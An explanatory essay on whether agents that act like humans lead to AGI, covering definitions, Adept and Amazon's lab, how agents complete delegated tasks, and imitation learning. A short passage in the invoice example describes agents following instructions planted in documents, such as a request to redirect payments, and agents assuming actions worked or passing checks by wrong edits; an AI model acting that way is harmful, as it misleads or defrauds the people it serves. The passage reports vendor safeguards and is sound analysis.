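# Whether building agents that act and interact like humans is a route to artificial general intelligence

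## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with mental abilities about as broad as a person's. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes the goal as systems with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans", and contrasts this with narrow AI, which does one thing well. Its example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply its skill to any other problem without heavy reprogramming. Researchers disagree on a more precise definition of AGI. Some define it by the jobs it could do, others by how efficiently it learns or by a list of mental faculties, and a system can meet one of these standards while missing another.

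An agent is an AI system that observes a situation, chooses an action, sees the result, and repeats this until it has finished a task. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent. But if a program is asked to find three plumbers, compare their prices and put an appointment in the calendar, and it opens a browser and does so, it is an agent. This is a delegated task, in which a person states a request in ordinary language and the agent works through many steps to return a finished result. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, distinguishes delegation from a closer coupling in which a machine extends a person's own thinking. A phone's map shows position and routes, but the person has not delegated the journey because they still decide where to go and how.

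Since about 2022, several companies have made agents that carry out delegated tasks central to their plans for AGI. The idea is appealing because so much paid work is now done on computers that a machine able to take over any of it on request would seem to have general intelligence, to need it, or to be what people meant by the term all along. These are different claims, and people in this field shift between them, sometimes within a paragraph.

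### Four readings of the claim

It helps to give the claims fixed names.

1. Definition: AGI is a system that can do whatever a person can do at a computer.
2. Requirement: nothing is AGI unless it can do whatever a person can do at a computer.
3. Sufficiency: a system that solved delegated tasks in full would bring everything else in general intelligence with it.
4. Method: building and training such agents is the best way to get to AGI.

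P stands for "can do whatever a person can do at a computer" and G for "is generally intelligent", where G has a meaning independent of P. Requirement is then the conditional G → P. Sufficiency is P → G, if solving delegated tasks in full amounts to P. Definition replaces the independent meaning of G with P, which makes both conditionals true by stipulation. Someone who adopts Definition can therefore call an agent that satisfies P generally intelligent without finding out whether it would learn quickly, understand people, or cope with a situation unlike any in its training.

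Method, by contrast, is a comparative forecast about engineering. It could be true even if Definition is a poor definition, because agents might turn out to be the best way to train some broader intelligence. Even if Definition is a good one, Method would be false if a system built for mathematics, say, acquired the other abilities sooner.

Different evidence bears on each reading. A stipulated definition cannot be false, but it can be useless, for instance if it picks out a machine that few people would call intelligent once they saw how it worked. A single clear counterexample would refute Requirement. Read literally, it has millions, since Isaac Newton and everyone else who lived before computers never used one, so its defenders have to mean something like "could learn to". Sufficiency would be false if an agent completed every task people gave it and still lacked some ability that belongs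 to general intelligence. Testing Method would require comparing the agent route with its rivals, which is hard while people disagree about whether anyone has achieved artificial general intelligence.

The phrase "whatever a person can do" is also ambiguous. It could mean the work of one person or all the work that people do at computers, which takes accountants, animators, chip designers, translators and many others. A system that matched one competent accountant could do a small share of that work, and would be useful but perhaps unremarkable. A system that matched the best specialist in every occupation would exceed any human being who has ever lived. Few of the people who make the claim specify which they mean.

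### Three senses of "like a human"

An agent can resemble a person in the interface it uses, the way it behaves, or the results it achieves. Suppose the task is to book a rental car. An agent that reads the company's web page from the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard shares the human interface. If it also hesitates where people hesitate, scrolls past the insurance offer and sometimes picks the wrong date, it shares human behaviour too. An agent that books the car in a second by sending one message directly to the company's reservation system shares only the result.

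In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook since 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguished acting humanly from acting rationally. An agent acts humanly if it does what a person would do, closely enough that an observer cannot tell the difference. It acts rationally if it chooses the action with the best expected outcome, given what it knows. Russell and Norvig favoured the rational approach, and remarked that people achieved flight once they stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics.

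Imitating a person and doing a task well can conflict. In Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an imagined interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine trying to pass for a person would make mistakes on purpose, because fast and faultless arithmetic would give it away. Anyone who wanted the sum would prefer a machine that didn't try to pass for a person.

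An agent that uses the same interface as people could be acting humanly or rationally. A perfectly rational agent might use a mouse because the software was written for people and can't be operated any other way. This is the main practical reason for building computer-use agents, which read the screen and use a mouse and keyboard as people do. Amazon describes such agents as navigating computers "as human users do", but it trains them by letting them practise clicking and scrolling until they succeed, which doesn't particularly encourage them to click and scroll the way a person would.

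Even the idea of matching human results is less simple than it sounds. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist also writing for the OECD, observes that a new technology often transforms the whole process it enters instead of doing what people did before. A firm that hands its expenses to an agent may no longer need the expense form, so a score for how well the agent fills in the form would be a poor measure of its value. Davis concludes more generally that measuring a machine's human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting how useful it will be.

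### Tests by conversation and by employment

Sufficiency also goes back to Turing's paper. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He thought the objection was strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could still play the game well. Turing therefore did not hold the equivalent of Requirement, since he allowed that a machine that lost the game might still think.

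Turing treated success at a parlour game as enough because questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later spelled out the underlying assumption that nothing could win the game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. The case for delegated tasks uses the same reasoning, but replaces the questions with requests for finished work. Turing also kept Sufficiency apart from Method. To build the machine, he suggested making something like a child's mind and educating it, and he doubted that it was wise to try to simulate an adult directly.

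Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, found it paradoxical that critics of the Turing test ended up demanding even harder and broader tests. They thought the Turing test put AI on the wrong track because it was too behavioural, too tied to language and not grounded in the physical world.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, made a similar proposal the same year in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace Turing's test with an "employment test". In the passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, a program passes if it can perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and progress is measured by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. Later in the article, as *What is AGI?* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes, Nilsson required only "at least the potential" to automate economically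 important jobs completely, so that the result would not depend on whether any employer had actually automated them.

Nilsson's abstract, which Adams and colleagues quote in full, starts from the claim that real human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. This has the form of Requirement, with paid work in place of work at a computer. Using employment as a test also requires the converse, that machines able to do those tasks would have human-level intelligence. Nilsson saw that this could fail, because engineers could in principle automate the economy one job at a time, with thousands of special-purpose machines, none of which had any general intelligence. He argued against working that way, and for "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with modest built-in abilities and can learn any of the thousands of jobs that humans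 do. His position therefore depends on how a machine comes to do a job, which a count of automated jobs or delegated tasks would miss.

Nilsson's test also includes physical work. The occupations in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The Foresight Institute treats making coffee in a randomly chosen home as a special case of his test. An agent that met Definition perfectly could fail at physical tasks like these because it has no hands.

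The best-known economic definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Definition because the systems must outperform people rather than match them, but looser because they must do so at most valuable work rather than all of it. OpenAI doesn't mention an interface or resemblance to human behaviour, so only results count. It also doesn't specify whether physical work is included or how to measure "most" (by hours, wages or number of occupations).

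An economic measure of AGI presumably suited a document about who should benefit from the technology and who should control it. OpenAI has since talked about AGI somewhat differently. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) emphasized what people will be able to do with AI and who will hold power, a change that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summarized as less emphasis on AGI. The old wording was still in the charter in September 2026 when, as the blog Tech Trenches pointed out, OpenAI's president welcomed listeners to "the AGI era" without showing that the company's new model met that definition.

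### Interaction as the source of intelligence

Nilsson and OpenAI care about what a machine can do for people. The Interactive Agents Group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead came to human-like agents through a theory of where human intelligence came from. Its paper *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) argues that life in large groups came first and favoured those who could communicate and cooperate, and that the resulting capacities make up much of what we now call intelligence. In the group's view, the common belief that people have complex languages and societies because they are intelligent "inverts the story". The group took the evolutionary part of its theory from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar.

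From this they concluded that building a machine that thinks as people do requires studying how people move, handle things and talk to one another, as well as how they think abstractly. They aimed to build an agent that could perceive and handle objects, understand and produce language, and respond capably to general requests. They began with simulated robots in a virtual playroom. The robots learned largely from recordings of people giving each other instructions there.

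This is a case for Method, and of all the positions here it takes human-like behaviour most seriously. But the argument has a gap. Even if the evolutionary story is right, it describes a pressure that acted on brains over a very long time and selected the ones that handled social life well. An agent that learns to reproduce recorded human behaviour learns from the results of that selection without undergoing it. Those results may be enough, since they contain a great deal of information about how to act sensibly, but that is a claim about learning from data, and the history of our species does not settle it. The group concluded, fairly modestly, that large-scale imitation of human behaviour is "a promising tool" for making intelligent, interactive agents.

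### Adept and Amazon's AGI lab

The present form of this claim comes from Adept, a start-up in San Francisco. Its chief executive, David Luan, had run engineering at OpenAI and then Google's large-model programme. His co-founders Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had helped invent the Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. When Adept announced itself in April 2022, with 65 million dollars from investors, it argued that models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could write excellent prose but could not act in the digital world. "We believe true general intelligence requires Transformers that can act", Luan said.

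Taken literally, Luan's statement is Requirement with a particular architecture attached, and the architecture can be set aside. The statement does not settle whether a model that cannot act lacks some part of intelligence or only lacks a connection to the tools it needs. GPT-3, for example, could not book a flight partly because nobody had connected it to a browser. The answer makes a large difference to how significant Requirement is.

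Five months later, Adept went further in *ACT-1* (2022), the post that introduced its first large model. Its "clearest framing of general intelligence" was a machine able to do at a computer whatever a person could do there, which matches Definition almost word for word. The next sentence states Method, saying that a model that learns to use every software tool, programming interface and web application would be "a practical path to this ambitious goal". Adept gives no argument connecting the two claims, and may not have thought it needed one. If AGI is mastery of the computer, training a model to use computers looks like the natural way to achieve it.

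ACT-1 was an early and limited system. It ran through a Chrome extension, and the user typed a request, such as one that would ordinarily take ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customers. The model then clicked, typed and scrolled to carry it out, slowly enough that Adept sped up the videos. It received a custom rendering of the browser window, rather than seeing the page as a person does, and chose among the buttons and fields on the page. Adept also wanted its models to use programming interfaces, which let programs communicate without a screen. ACT-1 therefore resembled a human only loosely, even in how it used the interface, and Adept cared about getting the task done.

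*A Human Centric Path to AGI*, by Greylock, one of the venture capital firms that led the investment, combines Definition and Method in a single phrase, "the most tractable definition of, and path to, AGI". It recommends the definition as tractable, meaning that engineers can work towards it. That is a real virtue, but it is different from capturing what people mean by general intelligence.

In 2024 Amazon hired Luan and other leaders of Adept and licensed its technology, while Adept continued with its remaining employees. That December, Amazon announced the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco in a statement by Luan and Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher. The lab would build agents that handle complex workflows "using the same tools we use as humans", such as browsers and code interpreters. Its aims also covered the physical world, which makes them wider than Definition's. Luan and Abbeel listed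 research bets that included reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for good outcomes) and learned world models, which a system uses internally to predict what will happen next.

The lab's first major release was Nova Act, a model and toolkit for agents that work in web browsers. Ahead of the launch in March 2025, Luan told GeekWire that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". This implies Requirement, because agents are a missing piece, and comes close to Sufficiency, because nothing else would remain to be found once the last piece works. Others at the lab reasoned more like the DeepMind group. daily.dev's *Useful General Intelligence*, a short summary of a talk by the lab's Danielle Perszyk, reports her view that general intelligence emerges through social interaction and not within individual models.

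Luan announced in February 2026 that he was leaving the lab. By then, GeekWire found, four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined Amazon were gone. Luan wrote that with "AGI so close" he wanted to spend all his time on teaching AI systems "brand new capabilities", and that he had a bet for what came next, which he did not describe. His farewell post is only weak evidence that he no longer thought agents were the last piece. Bryan Silverthorn, another recruit from Adept, then led the lab, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser.

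On 22 July 2026 Amazon confirmed to Millward (2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*) that it was "eliminating some roles" in its AGI organisation to concentrate on what mattered most to customers. Within days a spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that the San Francisco site would close. The team had about 80 people at its peak. At the end of the month, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was giving up development of most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single new one, under Abbeel. Amazon kept Nova Act as a product, and customers still use it.

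None of this refutes the thesis. Definition, Requirement and Sufficiency are claims about what general intelligence is and what accompanies it, so no corporate decision bears on them. A failed laboratory could count against Method, but only if we knew that its agents had stopped improving, or had mastered browsers without becoming more capable elsewhere. Amazon reported neither. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* mentions the growing doubt that large language models lead to general intelligence, but does not establish whether Amazon shares it. The lab was a small team that lost its leaders, inside a company that, in the same outlet's words, never led the race, and that is enough to explain the closure. The spread of the idea also proves little. Luan wrote on leaving that Adept's people and technology "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab", but even if that is true,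 it shows only that the labs find computer use worth building.

### An investors' version

The boldest statement of the view comes from people with a financial stake in the outcome. *2026: This is AGI*, an essay that the venture capital firm Sequoia published in January 2026, declares that agents able to work on long tasks are "functionally AGI". It presents itself as the work of investors, disclaims any authority to propose a technical definition, and offers a functional one instead: "AGI is the ability to figure things out."

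They break this ability into knowledge, which a model gets from its initial training; reasoning, which it does by computing for longer before it answers; and iteration, which agents add by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. They argue that coding agents had just made iteration possible. In their example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent starts from job titles, finds them uninformative, turns to conference talks and then to social media, drops a candidate who has just changed jobs, and after 31 minutes delivers one name and a draft email. The example illustrates a delegated task very well, but it is weak evidence because the essay does not identify a real search or report whether the candidate was any good.

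Sequoia's definition is much more lenient than Adept's. Adept wanted a system that could do anything a person can do at a computer, while Sequoia accepts agents that, by its own estimate at the time, could "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes" and that sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path". Sequoia also proposes a litmus test, which is whether one can hire an agent. This is Nilsson's employment test without his requirement that a single system be able to learn any job. Several of the "hires" Sequoia names are separate products for fields such as law, medicine and recruiting.

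The argument is that generally intelligent people can work alone for hours, fixing their own mistakes and deciding what to do next, and agents can now do the same, so agents are generally intelligent. In people, this ability comes with many others, such as remembering next month what went wrong today. Sufficiency is the claim that it must also come with them in a machine, which Sequoia assumes without argument.

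## How does an agent turn an instruction into finished work?

What it takes to finish a delegated task partly determines whether an agent that can do so will have other abilities too. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent, "Find out why the March invoices do not match the bank statement, correct the spreadsheet and send me a note." The spreadsheet lists £48,210 of invoices to customers, but the statement shows only £46,870 coming in, which is £1,340 less. The difference has two causes. One customer paid a £1,250 invoice on 2 April, after the statement ended, and somebody entered a £450 invoice in the spreadsheet as £540.

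### The agent loop

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, put the cycle that an agent repeats into two formulas, given here with slightly simpler notation. One describes how the agent chooses an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, h_t)$$

The other describes how the software responds, with a new state and something new for the agent to see:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = S(s_t, a_t)$$

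- $q$ is the task, meaning the owner's sentence and any files that came with it.
- $S$ is the software, here the spreadsheet program, the bank's website and the email program.
- $s_t$ is the state of that software at step $t$, including every cell, every open window, and whether the bank's website has logged the owner out.
- $o_t$ is the observation, the part of the state that the agent gets to see, such as a screenshot of the first thirty rows.
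- $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$ is the history of everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- $\pi$ is the policy, the rule (usually a trained neural network) by which the agent chooses its next action.
- $a_t$ is that action, such as a click on cell D14.

The sign $\sim$ means that the policy gives each possible action a probability and the agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities, so the same request can lead to different actions on two runs.

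The agent never sees $s_t$ itself. If a filter on the spreadsheet hides three rows, those rows are in the state but not in the screenshot, and an agent that adds up what it sees will get the wrong total. What the owner wants isn't in the equations either, and the agent learns it only from $q$ and from what it later finds or asks about.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it the instructions and the history as one long prompt. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back. This may happen hundreds of times before the model writes a message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

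### From the request to the note

Some stages of the invoice task are close to mechanical, while others, most clearly interpretation, depend on what the owner would want. The quickest way to make a spreadsheet match a bank statement is to overwrite its figures with the bank's. For the £540 entry, that happens to give the right answer, because the invoice was for £450. But if the invoice had been for £540 and the customer had underpaid by £90, the same edit would hide a debt, so the agent has to open the invoice to check. The April payment is harder, because the right entry depends on whether the firm records invoices in the month it sends them or the month it gets paid. The agent could look at how a late payment was recorded in February's sheet. If that doesn't settle it, the agent should ask the owner.

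An agent can ask its owner a question as one more action in the loop, and the reply becomes the next observation. In Codex, the message that ends the loop may be a question. The difficulty is knowing when to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of the instructions from tasks and supplied it at different points in the work. On a set of short tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, agents had a 0.80 chance of succeeding at least once in three tries if they had full instructions from the start, and 0.40 if they never got the missing piece. Their chance was 0.78 if they got it a tenth of the way through and 0.50 at 30% of the way, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Late information did less damage when the missing piece was an input, such as which file to use, perhaps because an agent can find some inputs itself. The samples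 were small, but the pattern makes sense. An agent can start reading statements before it knows which of two bank accounts matters, but if it has misunderstood what "correct" means, nearly everything it does afterwards rests on the mistake.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 ask questions at any point during tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better. *LHAW* uses the term "false confidence" for when an agent acts on an assumption without checking it with anyone.

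The agent next makes a plan. *OS Agents*, a survey by Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), distinguishes planning, which breaks a task into smaller ones, from grounding, which turns a step of the plan into something the computer can execute, such as a click at particular coordinates. Codex has a tool that lets the model write down its plan and update it. For the invoices, a first plan might be to pair each payment with an invoice and look at what is left over. The plan then has to change as results come in. The April payment explains £1,250 and leaves £90, which is divisible by nine. Bookkeepers recognise this as a hint that someone has swapped two digits.

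Carrying out a step is the most mechanical part and takes little of the time. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed two agents built on models from 2025. Planning took 53% of the time in one and 75% in the other, and assessing actions or their results took most of the rest. Clicks and keystrokes took less than 2%. The agents were slow (one needed twelve minutes to double-space two paragraphs), but the proportions show that most of the work is planning and assessment.

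An agent can recover easily from an error that the software reports. Anthropic lets its Claude models send several actions in one batch, such as clicking on a cell, typing 450 and taking a screenshot. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, tells them to run the actions in order and stop at the first failure, because after a failed click the text would go wherever the previous click left the cursor. Claude then gets a list of which actions succeeded, failed or were skipped, and plans again. Recovery is harder if the click lands one row too low and 450 replaces another customer's figure, because the software reports every action as successful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes assumes its actions worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step succeeded.

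When an agent reads a result, it also has to decide whose words count as instructions. One of the invoices might contain an instruction to send future payments to a new account. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in web pages or images even when they conflict with what the user asked for. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends treating everything on the screen as untrusted, so that text in a document can't grant a permission the user didn't give.

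The agent can check its arithmetic mechanically. Replacing 540 with 450 brings the spreadsheet to £48,120, and subtracting the £1,250 that arrived in April leaves £46,870, the figure on the statement. But an agent that had deleted the £1,250 invoice would get the same total and pass. A better check would test whether the owner would have made each change, which raises all the problems of interpretation again. OpenAI advises developers to check the outcome themselves rather than rely on the model's final answer.

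Finally, the agent writes the owner her note. She hasn't asked it to send a reminder to the customer who paid late, even if that might seem helpful. OpenAI recommends that users confirm purchases, transfers of data and anything else that is hard to undo. A good note would explain why the April payment stays in the March sheet, since the owner might disagree. In *The Claude Cowork product guide* (2026), Anthropic describes an office agent that cites the files and messages it used in the documents it returns. The citations make the work easier to check, but somebody still has to decide what the owner needs to be told.

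### Screen or command line

An agent can change cell D14 in two ways. It can look at a screenshot, click on the cell and type, as a person would, or it can use text, by typing a command or calling a programming interface (API).

An agent that can use any screen doesn't need an engineer to connect it to each program, which appeals to people who want generality. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) recommends visual observation and low-level control to help agents generalise. Working through a screen also fits Adept's definition of general intelligence, since people do nearly all their computer work that way.

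An agent that works through a screen can be slow and imprecise. Anthropic gives Claude 17 actions for using a screen, including dragging, scrolling and zooming in on small text, but warns that Claude may be too slow for some uses, may get coordinates wrong, and may need several attempts at complex spreadsheet operations. A short script would read every row at once, including those hidden by the filter. But an agent that works through commands can only do what the commands allow, and may miss things that are obvious on the screen, such as the default name a program gives a new object.

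*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use the screen with agents that use commands on 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs, with the same goals, starting points and automatic checks. The best agent using the screen completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best agent using commands had a stronger model and took less than half as long per task, but completed 48.2%. When the same model, GPT-5.4, was used for both methods, it completed 61.1% of the spreadsheet tasks through the screen and none through commands.

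This doesn't mean that commands are a poor way to work on spreadsheets, because the agents were limited to a library of ready-made commands that could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checks tested. They weren't allowed to edit files directly with their own code, as a coding agent normally would. When the researchers filled the gaps in the library, success through commands rose to 69.3%, which is an upper bound because they used the checks to find the gaps. Among the failed runs they examined, 94% of those using commands failed because of the library. Those using the screen failed because the agent got the sequence of operations wrong or couldn't find the right control.

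Coding agents with fewer restrictions came closer to matching agents that use the screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% through the screen on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks designed for screen-based agents. As a coding agent in Codex, it scored 54.0%, or 71.8% after an audit. Aggarwal and Welleck found almost no difference when they built the software themselves and offered the same operations through the screen and through an API. On four sets of tasks, the same models' scores with the two interfaces were within four points of each other, and the models did better with each interface on two of the sets.

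So once an agent can do the same things through either interface, the choice seems to matter much less for success. The screen's main advantage is that it works where nobody has built anything better. Developers in 2026 try to limit direct control of it. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write code that operates the interface, with loops and conditions, rather than issue individual mouse and keyboard actions, though the model still checks the results in screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page, the company's office agent takes over the user's screen "only when it has to". Both approaches are compatible with the goal of doing whatever a person can do at a computer, but an agent that uses a script to correct four hundred cells in a second doesn't act much like a person.

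### The harness

A model on its own only turns an input into an output. The harness is the software around it that makes it an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) includes in the harness everything that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it keeps its notes, when its work is checked and when it has to stop. This is much broader than the comparison in an earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Computer use*, which likened the harness to the hands on the keyboard and mouse.

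Much of this is needed because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its context window. The history $h_t$ grows at every step, so on a long task it no longer fits. Aggarwal and Welleck had their harness drop the ten oldest screenshots whenever there were twenty. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the whole conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. The shorter version can leave out something the agent needs. If the owner said early on that the firm records invoices by the date it sends them, and the shorter version omits this, the agent may later change the April invoice by mistake.

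Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this as a problem of irreversible decisions, because it is hard to know which details a later step will need. Its solution is to keep a complete log that the model can reread outside the context window. A separate memory tool lets Claude write notes to files for use in later sessions, so the owner might not have to explain the bookkeeping rule again in April. A harness can also divide the work among sub-agents, which are copies of the agent with their own tasks. One could read forty invoices while another went through the bank statement. Each would have a context window to itself, but the agent in charge would have to tell them about the bookkeeping rule.

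Pan and colleagues write a model as a function $y = LM(c)$, which takes a context $c$ and returns an output $y$. The harness assembles $c$ from the task and the history, and turns $y$ into an action. The policy $\pi$ in the agent loop is therefore the model and the harness together. Any score the agent gets measures the two combined, which makes it hard to say what the model itself can do.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Pan and colleagues ran one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on command-line tasks with different versions of the same harness design. It scored 36.0% with the original code and 57.3% when Codex ran it with a plain-English description of the design. This may be partly because the original code had been automatically tuned for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. On desktop tasks, similar changes to another harness changed the score by less than two points.

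Abilities also move from the harness into the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic had the harness clear the window and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, and the resets became "dead weight". The ability to locate buttons has moved into the model too. One of the agents that Abhyankar and colleagues timed used a separate, smaller model to find the coordinates of each button, whereas current models write the coordinates as text. The commentator rickhigh reports in *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed* that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, defines an agent as model plus harness. That definition names the right parts, but their contributions don't simply add up, because a harness that helps one model may do nothing for the next.

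Definition is the claim that AGI is a system able to do whatever a person can do at a computer. For that claim, it may not matter where an ability comes from. People use notes and checklists too, and we judge a bookkeeper's competence with those aids included. The source of an ability matters more for Sufficiency. An engineer could write a harness with a routine for matching payments to invoices, a rule about late payments and a template for the note, leaving the model little to do except read the documents. The owner would get the same note, but this would be a small example of what worried Nilsson, the automation of a job by special-purpose engineering. The note would be poor evidence that the agent could do the next job she gave it.

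## Does training an agent on human behaviour make it general?

If Method is right that building human-like agents is the best way to reach AGI, an agent that learns to act should gain abilities well beyond the actions it practised. We can check this by looking at how such agents are trained. Researchers mostly combine reinforcement learning, or trial and error, with imitation learning, in which the agent learns to reproduce recorded human actions.

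### Why DeepMind began with imitation

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a 2020 DeepMind paper, explains why training a helpful agent by having a person mark each of its attempts works badly at the start. Suppose someone asks for a toy duck to be put on the bed, and an untrained agent, moving more or less at random, manages this once in a thousand attempts. A person would have to watch about a thousand attempts to see one success, and nearly all the marks would be the same.

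Information theory puts a number on how little those marks teach. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, a mark of success or failure carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. For an agent that succeeds half the time, this is one bit. For an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts it is about 0.011 bits, so a person would have to mark nearly ninety attempts to convey as much. The person could instead compare failures and reward the less bad ones, but DeepMind expected such an agent to get stuck on a plateau early in training anyway.

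It traced the plateau to a theorem called the performance difference lemma, which relates the gap between an expert and an agent to the choices each would make in the same situations:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_{s} \pi^*(s) \sum_{a} \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s, a)$$

- $V^{\pi^*}$ and $V^{\pi}$ are the average rewards that the expert and the agent earn.
- $\pi^*(s)$ is how often the expert gets into state $s$.
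- $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ and $\pi(a \mid s)$ are the probabilities that the expert and the agent choose action $a$ there.
- $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the reward to expect if action $a$ comes next and the agent does everything after it.

A task might have two steps, opening an invoice and then typing the right figure, with a reward of 1 for getting both right and 0 otherwise. The expert always succeeds. The agent gets each step right one time in five, so its average reward is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is 0.96 below the expert's. Once the invoice is open, the agent's expected reward is only 0.2, because it still has to type the figure, so the first step contributes (1 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.16 to the gap. Typing the right figure earns the full reward of 1, so the second step contributes (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.80. Most of the gap therefore comes from the second screen, which the expert always reaches but the agent reaches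 in only one run in five. In a fifty-step task, the agent would almost never reach the later screens, where it would need a lot of practice.

So the agent has to visit the expert's states to learn what to do in them, but it can't visit them often until it performs well. Imitation may avoid this problem, because every term in the lemma's sum would be zero if the agent chose its actions with the same probabilities as the expert. DeepMind therefore proposed training the agent to copy people first and adding human feedback once it succeeded fairly often.

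This argument is about efficiency, and it supports a weaker claim than Method. Human behaviour can be the most efficient starting point even if an agent that copies it learns nothing beyond what the recordings contain.

### The playroom experiments

DeepMind tried the idea in its virtual playroom, where people worked in pairs and controlled the robots with a mouse and keyboard. One person, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something in the room", looked around and typed an instruction. The other, the solver, carried it out. In one episode the setter was looking at a red toy aeroplane and asked for the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table. The episode counted as a success, although a program that checked for the aeroplane would have marked it wrong.

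The researchers recorded 610,608 such episodes, about two years of play, with 320,144 different instructions. Their agent learned from them largely by behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. At each moment of a recording, the agent's network gives every possible action a probability, and training raises the probability of whatever the person actually did. Formally, training minimises

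$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t})\Big]$$

where $o_{\le t}$ is everything the person had seen up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the person's action, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network. DeepMind added exercises in matching words to images, and a second network that learned to tell human play from the agent's. The agent earned a reward whenever that network classified its behaviour as human.

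Human raters watched replays and marked each as a success or a failure. The agent succeeded 20% of the time with cloning alone. With all the additions, it succeeded 57% of the time, and 59% in live sessions with people. Human solvers succeeded more than 90% of the time.

In experiments set in a room full of toys, agents trained with rewards for human-looking behaviour did better at the tasks than agents without that training, but they were worse at predicting what a person would do next in recordings they hadn't seen. This is evidence against the idea that the closest copy of a person makes the best agent.

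The agents did generalise in some ways. DeepMind removed the roughly 23,000 episodes that contained an orange duck, but kept those with other orange objects and ducks of other colours. An agent trained on the rest could lift an orange duck, or name its colour, almost as well as one trained on everything. Training on one kind of instruction also helped with others. An agent trained only on an eighth of the recordings about placing objects reached 7% of the performance it had with all the data. Adding the recordings of every other kind of instruction raised this to 60%.

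*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Interactive Agents Team, 2021) made the limits clearer a year later. Its agent learned from almost three years of recorded human play in a simulated house with several rooms. It succeeded in over 70% of its interactions with people, about 75% of the human rate (the abstract gives 75% as the success rate itself), although the people weren't trying to make it fail. The agent could combine a colour and a shape that it knew separately, but it needed demonstrations of anything really new, such as an unfamiliar verb or object. Nobody in the recordings had asked another player to "clear" a table, and the agent couldn't do so until it had trained on about an hour of people doing it. Learning to deal with a new object, a drum, took somewhat under twelve hours of demonstrations.

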